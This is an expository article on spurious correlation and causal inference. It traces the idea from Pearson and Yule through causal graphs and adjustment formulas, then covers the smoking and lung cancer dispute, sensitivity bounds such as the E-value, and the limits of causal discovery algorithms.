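# Spurious correlation and causal knowledge

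## What "spurious" means and how causal graphs express it

A spurious correlation is a correlation between two variables that does not arise from one of them causing the other. Correlation here means any statistical dependence, linear or not, so X and Y are correlated if learning the value of X should change what one expects of Y. The distinction matters to anyone who wants to act on a correlation, because changing X changes Y only if X is a cause of Y. Statisticians have written about "spurious" correlation since the 1890s. Machine-learning researchers also use the word, often for a feature that predicts an outcome but that a model should not rely on for the task. Such a feature may or may not be a cause of the outcome, so this use does not always fit the definition above.

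In an invented example, a hospital's records show that patients who run regularly have less heart disease than patients who do not. Running may protect the heart, or heart disease may make people give up running. Age could also produce the pattern as a common cause, or confounder, since older people run less and have more heart disease whether or not they run. Hospital admission could produce it too, even if there were no correlation in the town as a whole. Running injuries and heart disease both bring people in, so a runner in the hospital is quite likely to be there for a broken ankle, while a non-runner must be there for some other reason, often heart disease. And if the records cover only thirty patients, the pattern may be chance.

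The correlation between running and heart disease would be spurious if age, admission or chance explained all of it. If there is also a causal effect, only part of the correlation is causal.

### Ratios, mixtures and drifting series

Karl Pearson, one of the founders of modern statistics, introduced the term in 1897 in a narrower sense, for the correlation between ratios that share a denominator. If three numbers x, y and z vary independently, the ratios x/z and y/z are still correlated, because a large z makes both ratios small. Pearson was worried about biologists, who often divide one body measurement by another before making comparisons. G. Udny Yule's textbook *An Introduction to the theory of statistics* derives a correlation of about 0.5 between the ratios when the three numbers vary equally in proportion to their means.

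Pearson also called correlations in mixed populations spurious. *Pearson's Shock*, a lecture slide by the computer scientist Judea Pearl, quotes him on "a mixture of heterogeneous groups", where two traits are correlated in the mixture but not within each group. If both traits tend to be high in one group and low in the other, knowing one trait helps us guess the group, which helps us guess the other trait. In both the ratios and the mixture, a third variable (the divisor or group membership) affects both correlated variables.

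Yule puzzled for years over a case that seemed to have no third variable. From 1866 to 1911, the share of marriages that took place in the Church of England fell, and so did the standardized death rate. Yule (1926), in *Why do we Sometimes get Nonsense-Correlations between Time-Series?*, reported a correlation of 0.9512 between the yearly figures. This could hardly be chance by the ordinary test of significance, because if the true correlation were zero, correlations from samples of 46 years would have a standard error of about 0.147, and the observed value is 6.45 times that. Yule still thought the correlation was "simply sheer nonsense".

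The test goes wrong because it assumes that each year's figure is independent of the previous year's. Both series drift, so 46 years contain far less information than 46 independent draws. To see how much this matters, Yule took two sine curves a quarter of a period apart. Their correlation over a full period is exactly zero. Over a short stretch, each curve is nearly a straight line, so the correlation is close to +1 or −1, depending on where the stretch falls. Longer stretches bring these extremes closer to zero, but for any stretch shorter than the full period, the correlations furthest from zero are still the most frequent.

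Yule also imagined an enthusiast who would explain the figures by the progress of science, which emptied the churches and lowered mortality. Science would then be a common cause of both declines, and the coefficient of 0.9512 is consistent with this. Yule rejected the explanation on common sense, but he also pointed to possible evidence, since he expected the correlation to fade if both series could be observed for much longer. Aldrich (1995), in *Correlations Genuine and Spurious in Pearson and Yule*, traces the two men's ideas through these and other cases in which the usual inference from a correlation failed.

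### Simon's third variable

By the middle of the twentieth century, a common cause had become the standard case of spurious correlation. In *Problems of Causal Analysis in the Social Sciences*, Suppes gives the rough working definition in applied statistics, which is that two variables are spuriously correlated if their correlation vanishes when one introduces a third variable and holds it "constant". He refers to a 1954 paper by Herbert Simon, the economist and political scientist, for a proper discussion of what this test can establish.

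The usual tool for the test is the partial correlation, which measures how far X and Y still go together, linearly, once one has removed what each shares with Z:

r(XY·Z) = [r(XY) − r(XZ) r(YZ)] / √[(1 − r(XZ)²)(1 − r(YZ)²)]

Suppose r(XZ) = 0.6, r(YZ) = 0.5 and r(XY) = 0.30. The numerator of the partial correlation is 0.30 − 0.6 × 0.5 = 0, so it is zero. The correlation between X and Y is therefore spurious by the working definition.

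But a mediator, a variable that lies on a causal path from X to Y, gives the same result. Around 1920, the geneticist Sewall Wright drew diagrams of causes with a coefficient on each arrow, as Denis and Legerski (2006) recount in *Causal Modeling and the Origins of Path Analysis*. Multiplying the coefficients along each path that links two variables, then adding the products, gives the correlation between them. If Z causes X with coefficient 0.6 and causes Y with coefficient 0.5, the correlation between X and Y is 0.30. It is also 0.30 if X causes Z and Z causes Y with those same coefficients. Z's correlations with X and Y are the same in both cases too, as is the partial correlation between X and Y given Z. Yet raising X by one standard deviation from outside would leave Y unchanged if Z is a common cause, and would raise Y by 0.30 standard deviations on average if Z is a mediator.

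Simon compared two correlations that each nearly disappeared when a third variable was held constant. In the first, groups with a larger share of married people ate less candy, and the third variable was age. In the second, marriage was correlated with more absence from work among employed women, and the third variable was hours of housework. Simon called the candy correlation spurious, because as people get older, they are more likely to be married and they eat less candy. But he took the absence correlation to be causal, because marriage brought more housework, which kept women at home.

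Simon distinguished the cases by assuming a causal order. For candy, the assumption is about as safe as such assumptions get, because neither marrying nor changing one's diet alters one's age. The assumption is less secure for housework. Women who already did a lot of housework could conceivably have been more likely to marry, in which case housework would be a common cause and the correlation would be spurious.

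According to Denis and Legerski, Simon had to make two assumptions to interpret even a two-variable correlation causally. He had to assume that the direction of causation was known in advance and that all other influences on X were uncorrelated with all other influences on Y. Simon regarded these as empirical assumptions that nobody could derive from the statistics under study. Denis and Legerski, however, think the second assumption is impossible to meet, because they take it to mean that no other variable in the universe may correlate with both X and Y. They would like to stop calling such work causal modelling.

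That condition is stronger than necessary. Resting pulse might correlate with both running and heart disease because running lowers it and a lower pulse protects the heart, which is consistent with a causal reading. Variables that affect both X and Y can make a causal reading wrong, and so can selection. The weaker condition, that neither is responsible for the correlation, is still demanding, and nobody can check it by looking at X and Y alone.

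### Causal graphs and blocked paths

Causal graphs make such assumptions explicit. A causal graph has an arrow from each variable to those it directly causes, and no cycles. *Causal diagrams for empirical research* (Pearl, 1995) treats every variable as a function of its parents (the variables with arrows into it) and a random disturbance, and assumes that the disturbances are independent of one another. So if a factor influences two of the variables, the analyst has to include it in the graph rather than leave it in the disturbances, even if it wasn't measured.

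The strong claims in such a graph are the missing arrows. In Pearl's opening example, farmers fumigate oat fields against eelworms. They choose which plots to treat, and their choice depends on last year's eelworm population, which nobody counted. Pearl draws no arrow from the eelworms present before treatment to the harvest because he assumes they can affect the oats only through conditions after treatment. An agronomist could dispute this assumption. Pearl takes it as given and works out mathematically whether it and the other assumptions are enough to estimate the effect of fumigation from the farmers' own data.

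To find which correlations a graph implies, one traces paths, where a path is any chain of arrows regardless of their direction. For three variables with Z in the middle there are only a few possibilities:

- In X → Z → Y and in X ← Z → Y the path is open, so X and Y will ordinarily be correlated. Conditioning on Z, which means looking only at cases with the same value of Z, blocks it.
- In X → Z ← Y the two arrows meet at Z, which makes Z a collider. The path is blocked to begin with, and conditioning on Z opens it.

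The general test is called d-separation. A set of variables blocks a path if the path contains a non-collider that is in the set, or a collider that is not in the set and has no direct or indirect effects in the set. If the set blocks every path between X and Y, it d-separates them, and the graph implies that X and Y are independent given that set.

If X and Y are instead independent causes of Z, then Z is a collider and r(XY) = 0. With r(XZ) still 0.6 and r(YZ) still 0.5, the numerator of the partial correlation is 0 − 0.30, the denominator is √(0.64 × 0.75) ≈ 0.69, and the partial correlation is about −0.43. It is negative because, among cases with the same Z, a lower Y is enough to bring Z to that level when X is high. An analyst who controlled for Z to remove a spurious correlation would therefore introduce one between X and Y.

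Selecting a sample can also condition on a collider. Running and heart disease both lead to hospital admission, so a researcher who studies only inpatients has conditioned on admission without entering it into a formula. Sampling on an effect of the collider causes the same problem. For example, a researcher might sample from the hospital's unpaid bills, which only admitted patients receive.

The examples also show how much one can learn from independences alone. X → Z → Y, X ← Z ← Y and X ← Z → Y all imply that X and Y are independent given Z, and they imply no other independence. Graphs that imply the same conditional independences are Markov equivalent, and no test of independence can distinguish them, however large the sample. The collider graph is not equivalent to these three, because it makes X and Y independent unconditionally but dependent given Z. Data can therefore sometimes provide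 evidence for or against a graph, and algorithms that infer graphs from data use such patterns, within limits.

Even choosing the collider in that example requires an assumption. Suppose X causes Z with coefficient 0.6, Z causes Y with coefficient 0.78, and X also directly lowers Y with coefficient −0.47. The direct effect and the effect through Z cancel almost exactly, and with unrounded coefficients r(XY) = 0, r(XZ) = 0.6 and r(YZ) = 0.5, the same correlations as in the collider example. To prefer the collider, one has to assume that such cancellations do not occur. This assumption, known as faithfulness, is often reasonable, but it concerns how causes produce data, and the three correlations cannot confirm it.

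### Setting a variable instead of observing it

A causal graph also gives a meaning to "what would happen to Y if we changed X". An intervention, written do(X = x), sets X to the value x from outside. To represent it in the equations, we delete the equation that determined X and replace X with x in the others. In the graph, this removes the arrows into X and leaves the other arrows unchanged. P(Y | X = x) is the distribution of Y among people who are observed to run, while P(Y | do(X = x)) is the distribution Y would have if everyone ran.

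Let Z be a common cause of X and Y, and allow for the possibility that X affects Y too. The joint distribution factors into P(z) P(x | z) P(y | x, z). The intervention removes the middle term, since Z no longer has any say in X. Summing what remains over the values of Z gives the adjustment formula:

P(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | x, z) P(z)

Adjusting for Z means comparing cases within each level of Z, then averaging over the levels, weighted by their shares of the whole population. The ordinary conditional probability P(y | x) weights them by their shares among people with X = x, which introduces the confounding.

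Under Pearl's back-door criterion, the formula is valid if the set of variables Z contains nothing that X causes, directly or indirectly, and blocks every back-door path, meaning every path between X and Y that has an arrow into X. The graph X ← Z → Y has one back-door path, and Z blocks it. The chain X → Z → Y and the collider graph X → Z ← Y have none, so the raw comparison is already correct, and Z must be left out of the adjustment because X causes it.

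Here are invented records for 1,000 people, this time drawn from the whole town so that admission plays no part. Half of them have some characteristic Z.

| | Runners | Runners with heart disease | Non-runners | Non-runners with heart disease |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Z present | 400 | 40 (10%) | 100 | 10 (10%) |
| Z absent | 100 | 30 (30%) | 400 | 120 (30%) |
| Everyone | 500 | 70 (14%) | 500 | 130 (26%) |

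Suppose Z is whether a person is under fifty. Age affects both running and heart disease, so it is a common cause and the criterion requires adjusting for it. The formula gives 0.10 × 0.5 + 0.30 × 0.5 = 20% for both runners and non-runners. Running therefore has no effect on heart disease, and the raw gap of 12 percentage points arises entirely because 80% of the runners are young, compared with 20% of the non-runners.

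Suppose instead that Z is physical fitness, that running makes people fit, and that fitness protects the heart, with every count in the table unchanged. Z is now an effect of running, so the criterion rules out adjusting for it, and the raw comparison is correct. If everyone ran, 14% would have heart disease, and if nobody did, 26% would. An analyst who adjusted for fitness anyway would wrongly report that running has no effect. The adjusted result of zero would show only that running doesn't affect the heart in any way other than through fitness.

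A randomized experiment would distinguish the two situations. If a coin toss decides who runs, and people comply, then nothing else about them influences whether they run, so the experiment removes the actual influences that the arrows into X represent. If age produces the correlation in the table, about 20% of each group should have heart disease. If fitness is the mediator, the figures should be about 14% and 26%.

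Without an experiment, a causal estimate depends on the graph. If income also affected both running and heart disease, adjusting for age alone would leave that back-door path open, and the formula would not give the causal effect. Adjustment can also reverse the direction of a difference, and whether to believe the adjusted figure or the raw one again depends on the graph.

### Pearl's line between associational and causal concepts

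The table shows that "spurious" cannot be defined in purely statistical terms. The same joint distribution of running, heart disease and Z fits one graph in which the correlation is spurious and another in which it is causal. Under a definition that mentioned only the distribution, the correlation would have to count as spurious in both graphs or in neither.

Pearl (2009), in *Causal inference in statistics*, generalizes this. A concept is associational if one can define it from the joint distribution of the observed variables, and causal otherwise. Pearl lists correlation, regression and conditional independence as associational, and confounding, randomization, intervention and spurious correlation as causal. He also classes "controlling for" a variable as associational and "holding constant" as causal. The working definition that Suppes reported blurs these last two, because it refers to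 a variable held constant when the statistician actually compares cases in which the variable happens to have the same value.

Pearl draws this line because a distribution describes a population under fixed conditions. The laws of probability don't determine how the distribution would change if someone altered those conditions, which is what a causal claim is about. So "behind every causal conclusion there must lie some causal assumption" that observation alone cannot test.

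He uses this point to argue against a popular definition of a confounder as any variable associated with both treatment and outcome. In the second reading of the table, fitness meets that definition but does not confound anything. More data would not help either. In a Bayesian analysis, the influence of prior beliefs about ordinary statistical parameters tends to fade as the sample grows, but Pearl notes that sensitivity to prior causal assumptions remains however large the sample gets.

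Chance differs from the other sources of spurious correlation. Whether a correlation exists in the population or only in the sample is a question about a distribution, so enough data of the right kind can answer it. Yule's correlation between marriages and deaths is an example if he was right that it was a fluke. If his enthusiast was right, the correlation came from a common cause, and more years of data would not have settled why the two series moved together.

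Even complete causal knowledge would not settle how to use a correlation. Suppose age fully explains the link between running and heart disease. A public health office that wants to prevent heart disease should then ignore the link, but a nurse who has to guess which people in the town to screen first, without knowing anyone's age, can use it. A prescription for heart medicine predicts heart disease even better, but it is an effect of the diagnosis, so a program meant to find undiagnosed patients would be useless if it relied on prescriptions. A legislature may even forbid the use of a real cause, for example by barring insurers from basing premiums on gene variants that raise the risk of heart disease.

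Whether a correlation is causal is therefore a separate question from whether to use it for a given task. Answering the first requires knowing how the data came about. The second also depends on what the prediction is for and whether the correlation will still hold where people mean to rely on it.

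## Whether a hidden common cause links smoking and lung cancer

In the invented records of runners, the same table of counts fitted two graphs, one in which running protects the heart and one in which it has no effect. Scientists faced a real correlation of this kind in the 1950s. Lung cancer patients had smoked more than other people. Either smoking had caused their cancer, or an unmeasured factor had made them more likely both to smoke and to develop lung cancer.

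### Doll and Hill's patients

Recorded deaths from lung cancer in England and Wales rose from 612 in 1922 to 9,287 in 1947. In *Smoking and Carcinoma of the Lung*, Doll and Hill (1950) looked for a cause among patients in twenty London hospitals. Their interviewers questioned 709 people with lung cancer and, for each one, a cancer-free patient of the same sex and age group, usually in the same hospital. Doll and Hill defined a smoker as anyone who had ever smoked at least one cigarette a day for a year.

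| | Lung cancer patients | Controls |
|---|---|---|
| Men who had never smoked | 2 of 649 (0.3%) | 27 of 649 (4.2%) |
| Women who had never smoked | 19 of 60 (31.7%) | 32 of 60 (53.3%) |
| Male smokers who smoked 25 or more a day | 26.0% | 13.5% |

Doll and Hill chose how many patients with and without cancer to include, so these figures give an odds ratio rather than anyone's risk of lung cancer. The odds ratio is the odds of having smoked among the cancer patients divided by the odds among the controls. For a rare disease, it is close to the ratio of smokers' risk to nonsmokers' risk if the controls smoke about as much as the population they come from. The odds ratio here is about 14 for men and 2.5 for women. The figure for men is imprecise because only two of the male cancer patients had never smoked.

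The interviewers nearly always knew who had cancer, and might have pressed those patients harder about their smoking. But they also interviewed 209 patients who they believed had lung cancer and whose diagnosis later proved wrong. These patients' smoking habits matched those of the other patients without lung cancer, so the interviewers' beliefs had not noticeably affected the answers.

The controls were also a problem because they were hospital patients. Doll and Hill found no significant difference in smoking between patients with different kinds of disease, and took this as evidence that the controls were not unusually light smokers. But the controls may well have been unusually heavy smokers. According to the International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), smoking also causes deaths from vascular and respiratory diseases, so it must have brought some of the controls into the hospital.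 If the controls did smoke unusually heavily, the comparison understates the correlation between smoking and lung cancer.

Doll and Hill pointed out that the patients had started smoking before they had symptoms, so the disease could not have caused the habit. They also considered a common cause, but dismissed it because they could not "envisage" one that would lead to smoking and then, 20 to 50 years later, to cancer.

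The two men next followed British doctors, who reported their smoking habits in 1951. Over the first four and a half years, the age-adjusted death rate from lung cancer among men of 35 and over was 7 per 100,000 for nonsmokers and 166 for those who smoked more than 25 cigarettes a day, with light and moderate smokers in between. Doctors who had quit were at lower risk than those who continued. The study did not rely on hospital controls or patients' memories of their habits, but the doctors had still chosen whether to smoke.

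### Fisher's genotype

R. A. Fisher, a geneticist and one of the founders of modern statistics, thought that Doll and Hill had dismissed a common cause too quickly. In *Alleged Dangers of Cigarette-Smoking*, his 1957 letters to the *British Medical Journal*, he offered two other explanations for the link. A precancerous condition might irritate the lungs and lead people to smoke, or a person's genotype might influence both smoking and cancer. Fisher's logical point was sound, even though he was a smoker and a consultant to tobacco firms (*Correlation, Causation, and Confusion*, The New Atlantis).

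The two main graphs are:

- smoking → lung cancer
- smoking ← genotype → lung cancer

Both the smoking graph and the genotype graph can produce any joint distribution of smoking and cancer. The smoking graph can do so because every joint distribution factors into P(smoking) × P(cancer | smoking). For the genotype graph, *Uniform consistency in causal inference* (Robins, Scheines and colleagues, 2003) uses a hidden cause with four states. People in one state always smoke and always get lung cancer, people in another always smoke and never get it, and the other two states are the corresponding ones for nonsmokers. Smoking and cancer are independent given the hidden cause because neither varies within a state. If each state is as common as the matching combination in the data, the graph reproduces the data exactly, even though smoking has no effect on cancer in it.

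No statistical test on smoking and cancer alone can therefore detect a hidden common cause, however large the sample. Measuring more levels of smoking would not help either, since one can add more states to the hidden cause. Fisher made the same point about the two facts that had impressed doctors most, the higher risk of heavy smokers and the lower risk of people who had quit, which he called "only reiteration of the main association". If a genotype explains why smokers get more cancer, a stronger version of it could explain why heavy smokers get even more, and people who manage to quit may have had a milder version.

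Fisher also had some evidence that genes influence smoking. In *Lung Cancer and Cigarettes* (1958), he reported on the smoking habits of male twins in Germany. Habits were distinctly different in 12 of 51 identical pairs (24%) and 16 of 31 fraternal pairs (about half). A critic suggested that identical twins might copy each other more. Fisher replied in *Cancer and Smoking* (1958) with data on 53 other identical pairs, mostly women. Habits differed in 4 of the 27 pairs who had grown up apart and 5 of the 26 others, so copying did not seem to explain the similarity.

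These numbers are small, but they are reasonable evidence that genotype affects smoking. Fisher had only general grounds for thinking that genotype affects lung cancer, such as that strains of mice differ in the cancers they get. Even if genotype affects both, smoking may also cause cancer, and the twin data provide no evidence on that.

Fisher's best-known argument against smoking as a cause of lung cancer was about inhaling. Among smokers in the London study, 61.6% of lung cancer patients and 67.2% of controls inhaled, which is odd if smoke causes the disease. Fisher remarked that anyone who blamed cigarettes should also believe that inhaling protects against it. But Doll and Hill had also compared the cancer patients with all the other patients they interviewed, allowing for age and sex, and found a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

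### How strong the hidden cause would have to be

The four-state genotype could account for the data as a common cause, but it is hardly believable biologically, since it would have to determine decades in advance who would smoke and who would get cancer. In 1959, Cornfield, Haenszel and colleagues asked in *Smoking and lung cancer* how strong a common cause would need to be to produce the whole correlation. Smokers had about nine times the nonsmokers' risk of lung cancer.

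Suppose people either have Fisher's genotype or do not. Let p₁ be the share of smokers who have it and p₀ the share of nonsmokers, with p₁ larger. Let r₁ be the risk of lung cancer with the genotype and r₀ the risk without it. If smoking has no effect, these risks are the same for smokers and nonsmokers, and the ratio of the two groups' risks is:

RR = [p₁r₁ + (1 − p₁)r₀] / [p₀r₁ + (1 − p₀)r₀]

Cornfield's bound is that p₁/p₀ must be at least RR. Multiplying out both denominators turns this into:

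p₁[p₀r₁ + (1 − p₀)r₀] ≥ p₀[p₁r₁ + (1 − p₁)r₀]

The terms p₀p₁r₁ and p₀p₁r₀ appear on both sides and cancel. This leaves p₁r₀ ≥ p₀r₀, which is true because the genotype is more common among smokers.

So the genotype must be at least nine times as common among smokers as among nonsmokers. Since at most 100% of smokers can have it, at most 11% of nonsmokers can. Heavy smokers had about 60 times the nonsmokers' risk, so by the same reasoning, under 2% of nonsmokers can have it.

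To explain the link between smoking and lung cancer, a cancer genotype would have to be very common among smokers and very rare among nonsmokers. Fisher's own twin data make this condition harder to satisfy. When one identical twin smokes and the other doesn't, both have the same genotype, so if the smoker has the supposed cancer genotype, the nonsmoker has it too.

The bound is also generous to Fisher. A genotype exactly nine times as common among smokers would suffice only if r₀ were zero, so that nobody without it ever got lung cancer. The genotype must also raise the risk at least ninefold, because the smokers' risk cannot exceed r₁ and the nonsmokers' cannot be below r₀. Ding and VanderWeele (2015), in *Sensitivity Analysis Without Assumptions*, combine the two requirements. If the hidden cause is A times as common among smokers and multiplies the risk by B, it can explain the whole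 correlation only if:

AB / (A + B − 1) ≥ RR

With RR = 9, a genotype that is 12 times as common among smokers would have to multiply the risk by at least 33. Setting A equal to B gives the smallest value that both can have at once:

RR + √(RR(RR − 1)) = 9 + √72 ≈ 17.5

The E-value is 17.5. To explain the whole association between smoking and lung cancer, a hidden common cause would have to be at least 17.5 times as common in smokers as in nonsmokers, or multiply the risk of lung cancer by at least 17.5, or both. A genotype would be just strong enough if every smoker had it, 5.7% of nonsmokers had it, and it multiplied the risk of lung cancer by 17.5.

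Cornfield's version assumes a single hidden cause that is either present or absent. Ding and VanderWeele don't need this assumption, and they also let the hidden cause affect smokers and nonsmokers differently. To get A for a cause with many levels, they divide each level's frequency among smokers by its frequency among nonsmokers and take the largest ratio. B compares the levels with the highest and lowest risk.

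If there are several hidden causes, A and B refer to their combinations, so individually weak causes can add up. For example, if eight unrelated factors each doubled the risk, and every smoker had all eight while half of nonsmokers had any given one, smokers' risk would be (2/1.5)⁸, or about 10, times that of nonsmokers. Each factor alone falls far short of 17.5, but the combination reaches it because only one nonsmoker in 256 has all eight. The absence of a single cause that strong therefore doesn't rule out confounding, although here confounding would require an extraordinary coincidence of causes.

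The E-value also covers only confounding, not errors in measuring smoking or bias from how patients were selected for a study. It is not the probability that a hidden cause of the required strength exists. Whether such a cause exists is a question about biology.

### The evidence that settled it

Cornfield and colleagues concluded that the excess risk was too large to come from an indirect association. Ding and VanderWeele (2014) say that this argument settled the causal role of smoking. It was certainly the most direct reply to Fisher, who in these letters had not named any genotype strong enough to explain the excess. But the argument is persuasive only to someone who already finds such a genotype implausible, and other evidence helped to make it implausible.

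Much of that evidence was of the same kind. *Two Surgeon General's reports on smoking and cancer*, a history of how the American reports reasoned about causes, lists what was available by 1964. Across seven studies that followed people over time, smokers died of lung cancer 10.8 times as often as nonsmokers, with individual results between 4.9 and 20.2. Even the lowest result has an E-value of about 9.3. Repeating a study does not remove confounding, but a genotype that explained the association would have had to be about as strong a confounder in each of these populations.

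The fifteenfold rise in lung cancer deaths over 25 years counts against a purely genetic explanation, since a population's genes do not change enough in that time to cause it. Fisher agreed that genes could not explain the rise, but said that smoking could not either. He argued that women had taken up smoking over the previous fifty years while men's smoking had changed little, yet lung cancer had risen faster in men.

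The long delay between smoking and cancer explains much of this. Doll and Hill had already noted in 1950 that most women old enough to get lung cancer had either never smoked or only recently started. They were more cautious than Fisher's opponents in the press about the rise in lung cancer, and thought better diagnosis might account for part of it.

Korteweg (1956), in *The Significance of Selection in Prospective Investigations*, observed that mathematical proof of a causal relationship would never be possible. He proposed requiring strong evidence against smoking and a low probability that some other factor was the main cause. Experiments on animals, including the "smoking beagles" of Duke University, showed that smoking could cause cancer, according to StatsChat (2013), a statistics blog. When an experimenter decides which dogs smoke, the dogs' genes can't affect whether they smoke, as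 people's genes might in a survey. The result carries over to people only if human lungs respond similarly, which is again a matter of biology.

Researchers could eventually test Fisher's genetic explanation more directly. Identical twins have the same genes, so if genotype explained the whole correlation, twins who smoke should get lung cancer no more often than their nonsmoking twins. According to StatsChat, studies of twins and of measured genotypes found that genetic differences contribute too little to lung cancer to explain the correlation. These results came much later. IARC says smoking was reliably established as a cause in the 1950s, so by its account the genetic data confirmed a conclusion scientists had already reached.

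In 2008, genome-wide studies found that variants in a region of chromosome 15 called 15q25 were more common in people with lung cancer. The region contains genes for nicotine receptors, and later studies linked it to heavy smoking and nicotine dependence, as *Bridging the clinical gaps*, a review of genetic markers for lung cancer, describes. These findings look a little like Fisher's proposal. He was right that genes influence smoking and that some of the same genes are correlated with lung cancer.

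*Chromosome 15q25 (CHRNA3-CHRNA5) Variation Impacts Indirectly on Lung Cancer Risk* (Wang, Broderick and colleagues, 2011) studied two variants in this region in 4,343 patients and 1,479 controls and found odds ratios of 1.44 and 1.35. Even if each of a person's two copies multiplied the odds by 1.44, the odds would rise only about 2.1-fold, far short of the ninefold effect that Cornfield's argument requires.

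Wang and colleagues also argue that the variants affect cancer mainly through smoking, since each copy is associated with about one more cigarette a day. Others had proposed that the variants affect the lung directly. If Wang and colleagues are right, the graph is variant → smoking → lung cancer, so smoking is a mediator and the variants are correlated with cancer because smoking causes it.

### What independence tests can orient

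Cornfield's argument, the beagle experiments and the genetic studies all used knowledge from outside the surveys. Some researchers have hoped to avoid needing such knowledge by measuring more variables. Data on smoking and cancer alone are not enough to distinguish the two graphs, but adding a third variable sometimes makes it possible.

Suppose a survey also recorded the price of cigarettes where each person grew up, and suppose price affects cancer only through smoking, if at all. The possible graphs then imply different patterns:

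| Causal graph | Price and cancer | Price and cancer, given smoking |
|---|---|---|
| price → smoking → cancer | correlated | independent |
| price → smoking ← genotype → cancer | independent | correlated |
| genotype affects both, and smoking also causes cancer | correlated | correlated |

In the second row, smoking is a collider, so conditioning on it opens the path between price and cancer. A person who smoked despite high prices is more likely to have the genotype, and therefore to get cancer.

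Discovery algorithms search for such patterns among many variables at once. Peter Spirtes and Clark Glymour, whose first names supply its initials, developed the PC algorithm, which works as follows:

1. Link every pair of variables with a line that has no direction.
2. Remove the line between two variables if they are independent, or independent given some set of other variables. Start with small sets, and remember which set separated each pair.
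3. Look for variables X, Z and Y where lines link X to Z and Z to Y but not X to Y. If Z was not in the set that separated X from Y, Z must be a collider, so orient the lines as X → Z ← Y.
4. Orient any other line for which one direction would create a cycle or a collider that step 3 should have found.

The remaining lines have no direction because they point one way in some Markov equivalent graphs and the opposite way in others. With only smoking and cancer in the data, the output would be a single undirected line.

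PC also assumes that no two measured variables have a hidden common cause, which makes it unsuitable for Fisher's question. If the second row of the table were true, PC would find that price and cancer are independent, treat smoking as a collider, and orient the line from cancer to smoking. The resulting graph would show cancer causing smoking, because PC cannot represent the genotype.

The FCI (fast causal inference) algorithm does not make this assumption. It uses similar tests but searches more widely for separating sets, and it marks each end of a line separately. An arrowhead at a variable means it does not cause the variable at the other end, a tail means it does, and a circle means the tests don't determine which. Arrowheads at both ends mean that neither variable causes the other and that a hidden common cause links them. From the second row, FCI would put an arrowhead at the smoking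 end of the line to cancer, correctly indicating that smoking does not cause cancer.

FCI could also rule out Fisher's explanation. Robins and colleagues work through a case with three variables whose order in time is known. Applied to the survey, their case shows that if all three pairs of variables are correlated but price and cancer are independent given smoking, the only remaining graphs are those in which smoking causes cancer and no hidden cause confounds the two. Third-row data would not permit this conclusion, even though smoking also causes cancer in that row.

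Genetic variants can serve the same role as price, and the disagreement over 15q25 is in effect about whether the variants and lung cancer are independent given smoking. This is difficult to test in practice because the test should account for everything about a person's smoking. Two people who both report smoking twenty cigarettes a day may inhale quite different amounts of smoke, so the variants could still be correlated with lung cancer even if they act only through smoking.

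### Faithfulness and near cancellations

These inferences depend on faithfulness, the assumption that variables are not independent merely because effects cancel out. Robins and colleagues use smoking and disease to show how this assumption can fail. Suppose smoking raises a measure of disease by 0.72, in standardized units, and a hidden common cause raises smoking by 0.9 and lowers disease by 0.8. The correlation between smoking and disease is then 0.72 − 0.9 × 0.8 = 0, so anyone who assumed faithfulness would wrongly conclude that smoking is harmless.

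Exact cancellation requires a precise coincidence among the three numbers. If they were drawn from any smooth distribution, the probability of that coincidence would be zero, which is the usual argument for assuming faithfulness. Statisticians often rely on faithfulness in ordinary practice, for example when they drop variables with small regression coefficients from a causal study.

Near cancellations matter too, because real samples are finite. If smoking raises disease by 0.721 in the example, the correlation is 0.001. In a sample of 10,000 people, the standard error is about 0.01, which is too large to distinguish this correlation from zero. A sample of 100 million would reveal it but would still miss an effect of 0.72001. For every sample size, there is some population in which a large effect produces a correlation too small to detect.

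Statisticians distinguish two kinds of consistency. A test is pointwise consistent if, for each population, the probability of error goes to zero as the sample grows. It is uniformly consistent if one can also choose a sample size in advance that keeps the probability of error low in every population where the effect is either zero or at least a given size.

Robins and colleagues prove that, when there may be hidden common causes, tests based on faithfulness can be pointwise consistent but never uniformly consistent. This means the tests will give the right answer with enough data, but nobody can know how much is enough. It also means that no valid confidence interval for the effect can reliably narrow to the true value.

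For the linear models it considers, the same paper shows that no uniformly consistent test exists, whatever else one measures. Learning the direction of an arrow from independence tests has the same weakness, even with no hidden common causes. A randomized experiment avoids this problem because randomization removes the arrow from the hidden cause to the treatment.

### How likely hidden common causes are

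A defender of the algorithms can reply that near cancellations are rare. Robins and Wasserman argued in *The Impossibility of Inferring Causation from Association Without Background Knowledge* (1999) that whether they are rare depends on how often hidden common causes are absent to begin with.

Suppose that 500 of 1,000 populations have no effect and no hidden common causes, while the other 500 have hidden common causes. If 2% of the second group have a correlation too close to zero to detect, a researcher who finds no correlation is almost certainly studying one of the first 500, since only 10 of the others would give that result. Now suppose that only one of the 1,000 populations is free of hidden common causes. About 20 of the other 999 would show no correlation, so a researcher who finds none is probably studying a population with a hidden common cause. That cause may be masking a real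 effect, or there may be no effect and only weak confounding, and the absence of a correlation does little to distinguish these two cases.

Robins and Wasserman think that the second situation is typical of epidemiology, economics and social science, because there are so many possible common causes that it would be surprising if none affected both variables. They conclude that observational studies can never reliably show whether a small effect exists. In their view, even a fairly large correlation does not justify a causal conclusion without knowledge of the subject.

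The E-value helps show why small effects are much harder to establish as causal. For a risk ratio of 1.2 it is only about 1.7, and a hidden cause of that strength is easy to imagine in almost any study of human behavior. For smoking and lung cancer it was 17.5. Judging a hidden cause of that strength implausible still required knowledge of biology, so the smoking case is not really a counterexample to Robins and Wasserman.

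Two of the algorithms' developers, Spirtes and Richard Scheines, coauthored the 2003 proof, so they did not dispute the mathematics. The paper defends the algorithms by arguing that uniform consistency may be too strict a requirement, because it guards against the worst possible population at every sample size. In a Bayesian analysis with a fixed prior that gives real weight to the absence of confounding, the troublesome populations become less probable as the sample grows, and the methods converge on the truth. The algorithms can also return "no conclusion" when the data fit graphs with different causal implications. Other common methods of choosing a model from data, such as stepwise regression, lack uniform consistency too.

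This is a fair defense of using the algorithms to suggest graphs that researchers can test against other evidence. It does not give the error rate of any particular arrow or establish which prior is reasonable. The 2003 paper says that the choice of prior depends on knowledge of the subject. For smoking, that would have meant asking geneticists and doctors how likely a strong hidden common cause was, which is more or less what happened.

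Liu and Xie (2025), in *When Is Causal Inference Possible?*, accept that observational data alone cannot show whether confounding is present, so they propose a test that also uses a randomized trial. The test compares the difference in outcomes between treated and untreated people in an observational study with the same difference in the trial. If the two results differ by more than chance would explain, the test signals unmeasured confounding.

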